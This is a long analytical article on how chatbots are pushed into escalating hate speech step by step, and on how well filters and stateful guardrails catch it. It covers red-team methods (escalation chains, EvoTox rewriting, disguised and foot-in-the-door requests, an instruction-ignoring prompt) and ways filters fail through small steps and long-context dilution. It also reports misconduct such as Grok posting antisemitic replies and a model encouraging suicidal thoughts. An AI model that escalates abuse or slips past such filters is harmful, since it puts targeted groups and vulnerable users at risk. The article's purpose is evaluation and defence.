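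With the researchers' settings, all four steps went through. With the "medium" default, the chain would have ended at the third step, after two texts that called for killing people. With the stricter default, the user would have received nothing. The fourth text would pass the "medium" default on its own, but the chain would have ended before reaching it.

The stricter default probably applied in 2023. Camden (2023), in *A Look at Google's PaLM API*, printed a sample request from October of that year with a threshold of 1 for derogatory and toxic text and 2 for violence. Google's *SafetySetting*, a reference page from the Gemini period, lists the thresholds in order, beginning with "unspecified". If the numbers follow that order and count from zero, 1 means "low and above" and 2 means "medium and above", which matches the stricter default. Camden may have chosen the values himself, so the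 match isn't proof, but the more specific parts of Google's guide also gave the stricter default.

The objection is largely right about ordinary use, since a developer who left the settings alone would probably not have seen the alarming texts in the audit's appendix. But changing the threshold took one line of code. Google offered the option for legitimate products such as games with violent dialogue, and anyone who wanted hateful text could have used it too.

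A stricter filter threshold would have withheld the call to kill disabled people, but PaLM 2 would still have generated it on request. In these chains, the model's training didn't make it refuse, so only the separate filter could have kept the text from the user.

The objection also doesn't explain the ratings. One of the nine examples that the "medium" default would have let through is a resentful complaint about university admissions, which got "low" for derogatory and violent content and "negligible" for everything else. The fourth text in the chain above, a call for mass killing, got the same ratings except for toxicity, where it was one level higher. Moving the threshold can't fix a filter that rates these two texts so similarly, because a setting strict enough to stop the call for mass killing will also stop a lot of ordinary bad-tempered writing.

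The "dangerous" ratings are especially odd. Google defined the category as content that "promotes, facilitates, or encourages harmful acts", which fits a call for extermination. Yet none of the 50 examples was rated above "low" for it, so this category wouldn't have blocked any of them under either default. Dutta and colleagues report that nearly 80% of all expansions got no dangerous rating. The filter rated probability rather than severity, but the probability should still have been high for a text that plainly encourages killing. Khorramrouz and colleagues call this a calibration problem, because the same filter gave its highest rating to some much milder comments by real people.

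### What changed afterwards, and what other models did

Dutta and colleagues told Google what they had found, and they write that, "thanks to their responsible approach", the company has since put stronger guardrails in place. They mention this in a footnote, without describing the changes or repeating the runs, so it is unclear how much shorter the chains would have become. In the 2023 version, they wrote that they would be relieved to see the filter catch their examples, but that such changes would make the audit impossible to reproduce.

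The researchers concentrated on PaLM 2 because Google gave academics free access to it, while the same experiment on GPT-4 would have cost more than $30,000 at 2023 prices. PaLM 2 also returned ratings, whereas another system might have shown only whether something was blocked.

For the 2024 version, Dutta and colleagues tried the method on open models, which anyone can download and run. Nine of them produced racist or antisemitic text: Tulu, Mistral, Vicuna, Zephyr, MPT, WizardLM, Guanaco, Alpaca and Dolly. All nine were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). None had an adjustable filter like PaLM 2's, so these chains mainly tested the models' own training. Each model refused at least one request when the team checked, so all of them had some ability to decline, but it didn't prevent the toxic text here.

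The published dataset, including PaLM 2's output, holds 1,344,391 responses. The word "Holocaust" appeared in 10,484 expansions. The researchers used Mistral to classify whether each of these texts misrepresented the Holocaust, for example by denying that it happened or blaming Jews for it, and it classified 94.9% as doing so. Mistral is a questionable judge because it was one of the models tested, but the researchers also read 200 of the texts at random and reached a similar result.

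Dutta and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 did better and were both "robust against the rabbit hole setting", which suggests that this kind of escalation was avoidable even with the methods of 2023. But the evidence is thin. It is a single sentence in a footnote, with no count of runs or refusals and no indication of whether the models declined at the first request or after a few steps. Outsiders could reach GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's services, so it also isn't clear whether the model's training or some other safeguard made the difference.

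### How people with mental illness entered the chains

Later researchers have used the dataset to study the drift between groups without generating more abuse. In *Navigating the Rabbit Hole*, Magu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) searched all the outputs from Mistral 7B, 190,599 texts in 15,401 chains, for attacks on people with mental illness, a group that none of the starting sentences mentioned.

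A small language model, Llama-3.2 3B, classified each text as toxic or non-toxic and listed the groups it attacked. It marked only 240 texts as non-toxic, including Mistral's refusals, so Mistral almost never declined, even if the small model made many mistakes. Mistral's chains averaged about 12 outputs, compared with 5.1 for PaLM 2. This difference is weak evidence about the two models' training, because PaLM 2 had a filter that could end a chain and Mistral didn't.

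Magu and colleagues then turned the chains into a network in which each attacked group is a point. When one output attacks a group and the next output attacks another, an arrow runs from the first group to the second, and the arrow is heavier the more often this happens. To find the mental health groups, the researchers matched names against 390 terms, most of them from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and removed false matches such as "mental health professionals" by hand.

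The finished network has 24,184 groups, 195 of which concern mental health. On most measures, these were more central than the others:

| Measure | What it captures | Mental health groups | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How few steps it takes to get there from other groups | 0.712 | 0.628 |
| Weighted degree | How often the group appears next to others in a chain | 952 | 371 |
| PageRank | How often a random walk along the arrows would land there | 0.000083 | 0.000041 |
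| Betweenness | How often the group lies on the shortest path between two others | 0.000010 | 0.000073 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. They show that chains often end up at mental health groups, and that these groups cluster together, so a chain that reaches one can easily reach more. The difference in betweenness isn't significant, so the groups don't serve as bridges between otherwise separate parts of the network. Magu and colleagues also found more labelling in the attacks on these groups than in the attacks on the groups from the starting sentences. In the framework they use, labelling is one component of stigma.

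The effect is real but smaller than one might expect from the very low p-values. For closeness, the effect size is 0.26 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every mental health group scores higher than every other group. A randomly chosen mental health group has higher closeness than a randomly chosen other group about 63% of the time. Mental health groups account for only about 2% of the network's total weight, although that is more than twice their share of its points.

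The comparison group also makes the result look stronger. Most of the other 24,000 names are rare, and the 2,500 most frequent names in the raw data made up over 92% of all mentions, so the average "other group" is one that Mistral's output hardly ever attacked. Comparing people with mental illness to groups that appear about as often would be a harder test.

Mistral may also tend to add people with mental illness near the end of long lists, after more familiar targets, which could partly explain their high centrality. When a model keeps its previous text and adds to it, a group added late appears alongside every group already listed and gains many connections at once.

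Magu and colleagues call the attacks "unprovoked", which is true in that nobody named these groups. But the original instruction allowed the model to add other targets, and the team tested removing that permission on PaLM 2, not Mistral. It is therefore unknown how often Mistral would have produced attacks on people with mental illness without it.

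## Do the models and products of 2025 and 2026 stop escalation?

Recent tests show neither that newer models reliably stop escalation nor that the PaLM 2 results still hold. Researchers have searched for questions that draw out more toxic answers, let models argue for sixteen turns, and compared chatbots on antisemitism. None has repeated the PaLM 2 procedure on a current commercial product. The evidence about repeated pressure is more direct for other harms, such as privacy violations. Grok, a public chatbot, posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, but the company's own instructions probably contributed more than persistent users did.

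### Searching for more toxic answers

In the PaLM 2 chains, each answer became part of the next request. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTox, a testing program that instead rewrites the question and keeps whichever version gets the most toxic answer.

A run starts with a question from a public set of about 1,900, such as one about getting past a firewall. A second language model writes five versions of the question, each meant to draw out a different kind of answer: homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist or generally toxic. The model under test answers each version in a separate chat. Perspective scores each answer on six attributes, and the highest becomes the answer's score. The version with the highest-scoring answer goes into the next round, unless the old question's answer scored higher. After ten rounds, the model under test has answered 50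 rewritten questions.

With invented scores, the first three rounds might look like this:

| Round | Score of the current question | Scores of the five rewrites | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.08, 0.21, 0.06 | The rewrite with 0.21 replaces the question |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.18, 0.09, 0.20, 0.15, 0.11 | The question stays |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.16, 0.31, 0.22, 0.07, 0.19 | The rewrite with 0.31 replaces the question |

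In this basic version, the best score can never fall, because EvoTox discards every rewrite that scores worse. It also asks each question in a new chat, so earlier questions can't affect the model's answer. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that the model becomes less resistant under repeated questioning. EvoTox measures how easily a persistent person could find wording that gets a toxic answer.

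Corbo and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, with 100 runs for each pairing of a tested model and a rewriting model. They compared EvoTox with random questions from the same set, two collections of malicious requests and several jailbreak methods. In every pairing, a random EvoTox run scored higher for toxicity than a random run of any other method more than nine times out of ten.

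These are rather weak baselines for EvoTox, though. Most of them try to elicit harmful help, such as hacking instructions, but Perspective scores abusive language, and a model can politely explain how to break into a network. AutoDAN, one of the jailbreak methods, got the fewest refusals, but its answers scored much lower for toxicity than EvoTox's, so a low refusal rate does not imply a high toxicity rate.

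The scores were also modest, levelling off in early trials at an average of about 0.35, below the usual thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Human readers were much harsher. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists, all from Western Europe, rated a sample of answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Answers to the original questions averaged 1.6, and answers to the final rewrites averaged 4.5. Perspective may have underrated politely worded prejudice. The human comparison also somewhat overstates EvoTox's effect, because the final rewrites had been selected for the highest score and the original questions hadn't.

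EvoTox got higher scores when an uncensored version of Vicuna rewrote the questions than when the tested model did, so a cautious rewriting model can make the target look safer than it is. Giving the rewriting model a record of its last five attempts usually made the search less effective, perhaps because the model handled the longer prompt less well. 81 people found the rewritten questions only slightly less fluent than the originals and more fluent than the jailbreaks, so a real user could plausibly type them.

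Llama 3 refused most often, but Corbo and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can miscount them. They didn't test any closed products. They ran three of the four models on their own machines, apparently without a separate filter, and those three date from 2023 or 2024. The results therefore mostly show what training could prevent in an earlier generation of models.

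### Long arguments that nobody pushes

*Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, a 2026 study of derogatory speech in Bangla, has some evidence on whether language gets worse simply because a conversation goes on for a long time. It reports 3,110 dialogues between language models, each 16 turns long, drawn from a set of 53 derogatory items. The first turn cast one model as the aggressor and the other as the victim.

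Most of the quarrels died down. The average escalation score was 1.04 out of 5, and only 0.48% of the dialogues, about 15, ended without a resolution. In 0.68%, or about 21 dialogues, a model used slurs that weren't in the prompt. The models introduced 57 new derogatory words in those dialogues.

The aggressor calmed things down in 86.69% of the dialogues, and the victim did in 12.83%. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* presents this as a trained reflex to apologize when accused, whatever the dispute is about. That may be right, but people would also expect the aggressor to apologize first, so the pattern alone can't show whether the models understood the insult.

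The main difference from the PaLM 2 chains is that nobody in these dialogues kept asking for worse language. Sixteen turns of hostility alone did not produce much escalation, but we can infer little from the Bangla result about how the same models would respond to a user who asks for more toxicity at every step.

Long exchanges are also hard to score for toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares human labels on news comments with labels from two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet. Only 7.6% of the comments were toxic. From the first comment to the fifth level of replies, toxicity fell by 0.6 percentage points according to the human labels but rose by 4.7 points according to Haiku's. About 90% of Haiku's error came from false alarms that became more common deeper in the thread, and Sonnet's labels had the same problem.

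These were conversations between people, so the error may differ in size in chains of model output. But a study that uses a language model as its only judge could report escalation that never happened. Such a bias would make a low score like the one in the Bangla dialogues more convincing, but it is more of a concern for studies that find a gradual rise. Traditional classifiers aren't necessarily more reliable, because one in the comparison exaggerated the fall in toxicity instead.

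### How chatbots handle antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, compared six well-known chatbots between August and October 2025. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), its researchers held more than 25,000 chats about anti-Jewish tropes, anti-Zionist claims and extremist narratives. JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* lists the overall scores out of 100, and Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* gives the versions of all but Grok:

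| Chatbot | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Sonnet 4 | 80 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 50 |
| Gemini | 2.5 | 49 |
| Llama | 4 | 31 |
| Grok | not given | 21 |

ADL's test used five formats: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and questions about images. The multi-step conversations weren't meant to wear the model down, because ADL wanted to know how chatbots respond to average users, not bad actors.

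On average, the chatbots did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, with multi-step conversations in between. A single request to summarize a hateful article could apparently draw a worse response than several turns of ordinary conversation. In one test, researchers gave the chatbots an article denying the Holocaust and asked for a summary and supporting arguments.

The scores measure more than whether a chatbot writes hateful text. Daniel Kelley of ADL told JNS that chatbots scored higher if they refused and explained why, and lower if they went along with the request. A chatbot could presumably lose points for a bare refusal, which would count as a complete success in an audit of toxic output. Grok got zero on 5 of the 15 tests, and ADL described those answers as supporting biased narratives instead of countering them. But Grok did very well on the survey questions, so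 anyone who had tested it only with direct questions about Jews would have concluded that its guardrails were fine.

The overall score also depends on ADL's view of which anti-Zionist claims are antisemitic, and not everyone shares that view. All six chatbots tended to handle classic anti-Jewish tropes better than the rest of the material, so the overall scores understate how well they handled those tropes.

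ADL has also tested open models with more pressure inside a single message. According to The Forward, one prompt insisted that the model was able to answer and told it to ignore any instructions to the contrary. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 out of 100 and Google's Gemma 3 scored 57. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 94 and the newer GPT-5 scored 75. OpenAI's safe-completion training may partly explain GPT-5's lower score, since it encourages partial answers where an older model might have refused, and this test gave higher scores for rejecting or evading the request. GPT-5's 75 here can't be compared with its 57 in the larger comparison, because the questions and scoring differed.

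Chatbots that behave well in English may behave worse in other languages. In March 2026, ADL collected 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to questions in English and Persian, according to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian*. All four rejected antisemitic claims less effectively in Persian. One question contained a common Persian slur about Jewish behavior, and the Persian answers mostly treated the question as one about political science. The study used only eight prompts, too few to show how large the difference is in general.

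### Hate in disguised requests

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), benchmarks for responsible AI are becoming more common but aren't keeping up with AI advances and deployments. One of the newest is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tested eight models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Each request is a single message with no prior conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test escalation, but it does show how fairly recent models respond to plain and disguised requests for hateful text.

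The team chose 24 harmful requests in each of 11 categories. They sent each one to the models in plain form and again inside various jailbreaks, such as a role-play. Automated judges then decided whether each answer made the harm seem acceptable or helped someone carry it out. For hate, a finished piece of hateful rhetoric that someone could distribute can count as help, even if it contains no instructions. The benchmark's main measure is the "resilience gap":

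resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to disguised requests

A larger gap means that the disguises did more damage. The overall gap was 7.57 percentage points, but it varied a lot between categories:

| Category | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, disguised | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
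| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The gap for hate is small mainly because the models already handled plain requests badly. They were more than eleven times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a plain request for hateful text as to one about violent crime, so someone who wants hateful text from these models may not need a jailbreak.

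The exact figures for hate are not very reliable, however. Eight models each answered 24 plain requests, so 17.71% is 34 unsafe answers out of 192. Eight more unsafe answers would have closed the gap. The requests also weren't a random sample, because the team selected them partly by how models responded.

The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller ones and was 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether these last three recognized the disguise and refused because of it or failed to understand the request. Recognizing a disguise would help little against someone who asks in plain words for the next text to be worse.

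The judges also made many mistakes. On 859 answers with human labels, they passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't be right for the benchmark as a whole. If the judges had flagged 37.9% of safe answers there, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9% even if every answer was safe, but it was 18.65% for disguised requests. The judges must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark contained more obvious refusals. This means that nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but consider the judges stable enough for ranking models.

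### Four turns of pressure on an agent

The best evidence on how recent commercial models respond to repeated pressure comes from agents that operate a phone. *Alignment Is Local* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. Most of the harms it covers are unrelated to toxicity, such as reading out other people's personal details, turning off security settings and confirming a transfer without consent. One of the six categories is posting harmful content from the device, but the paper doesn't report results for it separately.

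The researchers captured 43 phone screens and specified a harmful goal for each. For each goal, they made four requests, each in a new conversation, and ran two chains of four turns that moved gradually towards the goal. They ran every test once with a plain system prompt and once with a short added instruction to refuse risky operations. This instruction was the guardrail they tested, and the setup had no separate filter.

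An attack counted as successful if an answer, or the conversation as a whole, materially advanced the harmful goal. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the first judgment, and two researchers then checked every verdict without knowing which model had written the answer. They judged only what the agents wrote, not whether the phone would have carried it out.

| Model | Plain prompt, single request | Plain prompt, chain | Guardrail, single request | Guardrail, chain |
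|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 53.5% | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 62.8% | 14.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 79.1% | 37.2% | 58.1% |

With the guardrail on, chains succeeded about 20 points more often than single requests for all three models. For two of the models, the guardrail worked about as well in chains as in single requests, so it did not wear off during the conversation. It reduced successful attacks on Claude by 9.9 points for single requests and 9.3 points for chains, and on GPT-5.6 Sol by 25.6 and 27.9 points. Chains also succeeded more often than single requests against these two models without the guardrail.

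The guardrail lost much of its effect only for Qwen, where the reduction fell from 39.5 points to 21.0. Even this drop is hard to interpret because Qwen without the guardrail already failed on more than three-quarters of single requests, which left little room for chains to do worse.

There is also a simpler explanation for the 20 points. A chain gives the attacker four chances instead of one. Suppose each turn had the same chance of success as a single request, and each turn's result was independent of the others. If p is the success rate for a single request, the chance that at least one of four turns succeeds is

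1 − (1 − p)⁴

For Claude with the guardrail, p is 0.238, so the formula gives 66%. It gives 47% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 84% for Qwen. The actual rates for chains were lower, at 44%, 35% and 58% respectively. The extra chances alone could therefore account for the whole increase, even if the conversation did not weaken the model.

The assumption is crude, because an attacker may request very little in the early turns of a chain, and a model that refuses once will probably refuse a similar request. A fairer comparison would count how often at least one of the four single requests for the same goal succeeded. An and colleagues collected the necessary answers but report each single request separately. For a phone's owner, it hardly matters whether the fourth attempt worked because the agent's resistance had weakened or by chance.

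The study also compared requests that named the harmful goal with requests that hid it in a routine task. With the guardrail on, requests that hid the goal succeeded more often for all three models, by 9.3 percentage points for Qwen and 3.5 each for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of 3.5 points is three requests out of 86, so the evidence for those two models is weak. If the pattern is real and holds for toxicity, the PaLM 2 procedure would be a fairly easy test for this kind of guardrail, because every request in it openly asked for more toxic text.

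### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Users on X can tag Grok in a thread, and it replies publicly.

Musk at first blamed the users, writing the next day that Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please, which made it easy to manipulate. In a public apology on 12 July, xAI put more of the blame on its own instructions. It said it had changed code that ran before the language model, and that the change was live for about 16 hours. xAI had instructed Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. According to the company, this led Grok to echo extremist views from the threads it was replying to.

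On this account, users and instructions both contributed, but the instructions were the deciding factor. People post hateful things on X every day, and Grok had usually replied without joining in. Once xAI had told it to match the tone of a thread, a hateful thread worked a little like the earlier steps of an escalation chain. Unlike in such a chain, nobody had to ask for more toxic text, because the standing instruction already pushed the reply in that direction.

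Gizmodo mentions another explanation, that Musk had encouraged further training that made the model behave this way. xAI denied that the underlying model was the cause. The company has an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text that it could delete, but the sudden start of the behavior fits its account fairly well. The best test would be to run the same model on the same threads with and without the added lines.

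Even if xAI is right about the instructions, they can't be the whole explanation. A model firmly trained against hate speech would refuse to praise Hitler even when instructed to give edgy replies. A filter on the finished text could also have stopped the posts. On the day of the incident, xAI announced that it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that no effective filter was checking the replies until then.

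Gizmodo also describes a later scandal in which Grok produced sexual images of real people and of children. That was also a serious guardrail failure, but it involved images rather than escalating abuse.

ADL began comparing chatbots the month after the antisemitic posts, when xAI had already removed the instructions, and Grok still came last. The two cases aren't directly comparable, since ADL tested whether chatbots recognize and counter hateful claims, not whether they post them unprompted on social media. But removing the instructions evidently hadn't made Grok able to recognize antisemitism when a user brought it into the conversation.

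## Why do small steps get through, and does following the whole conversation help?

Small steps can get past guardrails both across separate requests and within a single conversation. In the PaLM 2 audit, every step was a separate request, so no earlier conversation could have weakened the guardrails. In an ordinary chat, the model receives each new message along with everything written so far, including its own earlier answers. A remedy that works on a long chat may not work on separate requests.

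### When every request is new

If someone had written the fifth text of a PaLM 2 chain by hand and sent it with the same instruction, the model would have been in the same position as after five real steps. Only the toxicity of the text could build up. That leaves three explanations, which can all be true at once.

One possible explanation is that rewriting a sentence looks like editing, so a model may refuse it less often than a request to write abuse from scratch. ADL's finding that chatbots did worst when summarizing documents fits this. However, PaLM 2 also escalated when the request contained only the name of a group, with no sentence to edit. A direct test would be to ask a model for equally toxic text from scratch. If it complied just as often, the editing task would not explain why small steps get through.

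Another possible explanation is that the prompt already contains toxic text, and after a paragraph of abuse, more abuse is a likely continuation. This can't explain the first step, because chains that began with "nice people" escalated too, but it may explain how later steps reached calls for mass killing. This explanation would be wrong if asking once for the most toxic possible version of the bland sentence produced text as extreme as the fifth step did.

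The last explanation is that the filter scored each exchange by itself. Small steps help indirectly against such a filter. Suppose it blocks at 0.7 and the latest text scores 0.5. A rewrite that adds 0.1 gets through and can serve as the next starting point, while one that adds 0.3 is blocked, which ends the chain. Someone who raises the score in small steps will therefore usually get closer to the threshold before the first block.

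But the worst texts that PaLM 2 returned were blatant on their own, so the filter needed to rate them more accurately, not to see the earlier steps. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about ChatGPT users in mental distress, says the company's own safeguards also missed some content, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was. One could test whether the missing history mattered by running the same filter with and without the earlier steps. If both versions stopped the chain at the same point, the history made no difference.

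### When the conversation builds up

In a real chat, a model's earlier replies become part of its next prompt. After it has written three insults, a fourth, slightly nastier one continues the pattern that a refusal would break.

Attacks that work this way often succeed against unprotected models. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested seven multi-turn attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On average, the methods achieved 74.9% of the harmful goals. One method uses the "foot-in-the-door" effect from psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. It achieved 80.8% of the goals.

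These rates don't show that earlier compliance caused the attacks to succeed, because the attacks also involve several tries, as in the study of phone agents. A cleaner experiment would put the same final request after three histories of equal length: one in which the model complied, one in which it refused, and one about something else. If the request succeeded equally often after all three, the model's earlier compliance would not explain the success.

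Safety training may also weaken as a conversation gets longer, regardless of what the model has already agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards many messages later. OpenAI's access to the logs gives this statement weight, but the company gave no numbers, and the statement concerns people in distress rather than people who want abusive output. The Bangla quarrels between models mostly died down within sixteen turns, which suggests that length alone doesn't make a model more toxic.

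Small steps may get through because the model drifts away from its usual character. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), earlier research found significant drift in Llama 2 70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift inside three newer open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

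They had each model answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, and compared them with the activations from its normal answers:

Assistant Axis = average activations in normal answers − average activations in character

An answer's position on this axis shows how close the model is to its usual helpful manner. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to identify as someone else, and pushing them towards it reinforced harmless behavior.

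Coding questions and other bounded tasks kept the models near their usual character. Emotional disclosures and questions about the models' own workings moved them away from it, so topic seems to matter as well as length. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues reduced such harm with activation capping, which keeps the activations within a normal range along the axis. They report that this did not make the models less capable.

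Drift probably doesn't explain toxic rewriting. Making a sentence nastier is a bounded editing task, and a model could do it repeatedly while staying close to its assistant role. "Reviewer" is one of the roles closest to the assistant end of the axis. Researchers could check by measuring a model's position on the axis during an escalation chain. If the position stayed the same while the abuse got worse, drift would not be the explanation.

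### Why filters miss things in long texts

The obvious remedy is to give the filter the whole conversation. Unfortunately, filters get much worse as their input gets longer, as Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, found when they tested 15 open filters, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. They placed safe and unsafe texts inside harmless passages from Wikipedia and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the share of unsafe texts that the filters caught fell by 50 percentage points. Five of the filters show how much this varied:

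| Filter | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 4,096 words | Caught at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

(At the greatest length, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues counted those as errors.)

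The decline may occur because the filters handle long inputs poorly or because the harmless text dilutes the unsafe part. To test which, Chen and colleagues also filled the whole length with copies of the unsafe text. The average catch rate fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with these copies and from 76.0% to 25.1% with the Wikipedia padding, so most of the decline comes from dilution.

The researchers also observed the dilution inside six of the filters. Language models use a mechanism called attention to give some words in their input more weight than others. As the padding grew, the share of attention on the unsafe passage shrank to between a third and a fifth of its original size, and the model favored the answer "unsafe" over "safe" by a smaller margin. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage, the catch rate rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they kept the same amount of harmless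 text instead, it fell to 24.0%.

Padding from real chatbot conversations had a similar effect, lowering the six filters' average catch rate from 68.7% to 27.3%. Dilution should still be a smaller problem in an escalation chain where every answer is abusive, since that is more like the repeated copies, and a larger one when a user makes a few toxic requests in a long, otherwise ordinary chat.

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found further signs of dilution in real multi-turn attacks. It tested four models as filters, giving them either the full conversation or only its last five turns. Three did worse with the full conversation, and the fourth did equally well either way. Llama Guard 4's F1 score was 0.42 with the full conversation and 0.51 with the last five turns.

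Chen and colleagues' simplest remedy is to cut the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, have the filter judge each one, and block the input if any chunk is unsafe. With chunk size adjusted to input length, this raised the average F1 score of six filters on the Wikipedia test from 64.9 to 82.0 out of 100.

More chunks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 64 chunks is

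1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 47%

F1 accounts for false alarms and still rose, so the problem was manageable in this test. But chunking has a more basic drawback for slow escalation, because the filter again judges each piece alone and can miss harm spread over many turns.

### Adding up the risk

A filter can also keep a running estimate of risk and update it after every turn. Suppose a user asks the newspaper's chatbot for one remark after another about a neighbour. An ordinary filter scores each answer and blocks at 0.7. A second filter keeps a total that fades a little with each turn, and steps in when it reaches 1.5:

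total = 0.8 × previous total + score of this turn

| Turn | What the chatbot writes | Score of this turn | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A joke about the neighbour's hedge | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | A dig at his clothes | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | A remark about his intelligence | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 4 | An insult to his whole family | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| 5 | A claim that the street would be better without him | 0.52 | 1.36 |
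| 6 | A hint that he should watch his back | 0.58 | 1.67 |

No turn reaches 0.7, so the ordinary filter lets all six through. The running total passes 1.5 on the sixth turn, when the user already has five of the texts. If the filter checks the total only after showing the answer, the user has all six.

The same rule would interrupt some innocent users. A novelist polishing a quarrel between two characters might score 0.35 on every turn, with no escalation, and would reach a total of 1.5 on the ninth. A patient user could also evade the rule by sending harmless turns. After three turns that score 0, the total from turn 5 falls from 1.36 to 0.70, and the sixth text then raises it to only 1.14. If earlier scores faded more slowly, the filter would catch the patient user but interrupt the novelist sooner.

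### Three systems that follow the conversation

DeepContext comes from the company Highflame and learns its updating rule from examples. A small language model turns each user message into a list of numbers, with more weight on words that matter for safety. A second network keeps another list of numbers as its memory of the conversation and updates it after each message:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × update

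The network calculates a separate value z, between 0 and 1, for each number in the memory. The closer z is to 1, the more of the old number the network replaces. A classifier then estimates the risk from the memory and the latest message, so an openly harmful message can still trigger it immediately.

The developers trained the system on 437,058 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it missed about 36 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 28 (3.5%) of the harmless conversations. Attacks made up about a fifth of the test conversations. If they made up only one in a hundred, about four out of five flags would be false alarms with the same error rates.

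DeepContext took an average of 4.24 turns to detect an attack. Many multi-turn jailbreaks begin with harmless questions, so a flag at that point can still come before the model gives a harmful answer. In an escalation chain, every answer may already be abusive, so the model could have produced four toxic texts by then.

Albrethsen and colleagues credit DeepContext's memory for its lead over other filters, such as Llama Guard 4, which caught 42% of the jailbreaks, and Qwen3Guard, which caught 36%. But DeepContext also came first on a test of single messages, where memory can't help, so its training may explain part of the lead. Running it with its memory cleared after every turn would show how much of the lead depends on memory.

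Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call the underlying problem "conversational risk accumulation". Their framework calculates three signals after each turn:

- drift, which is how far the conversation has moved from the user's original purpose
- information, which is how much sensitive detail the model has disclosed about people, organizations or places
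- compliance trend, which is whether the model is refusing less often than before

A basic version adds them up with fixed weights:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × information + 0.20 × compliance trend

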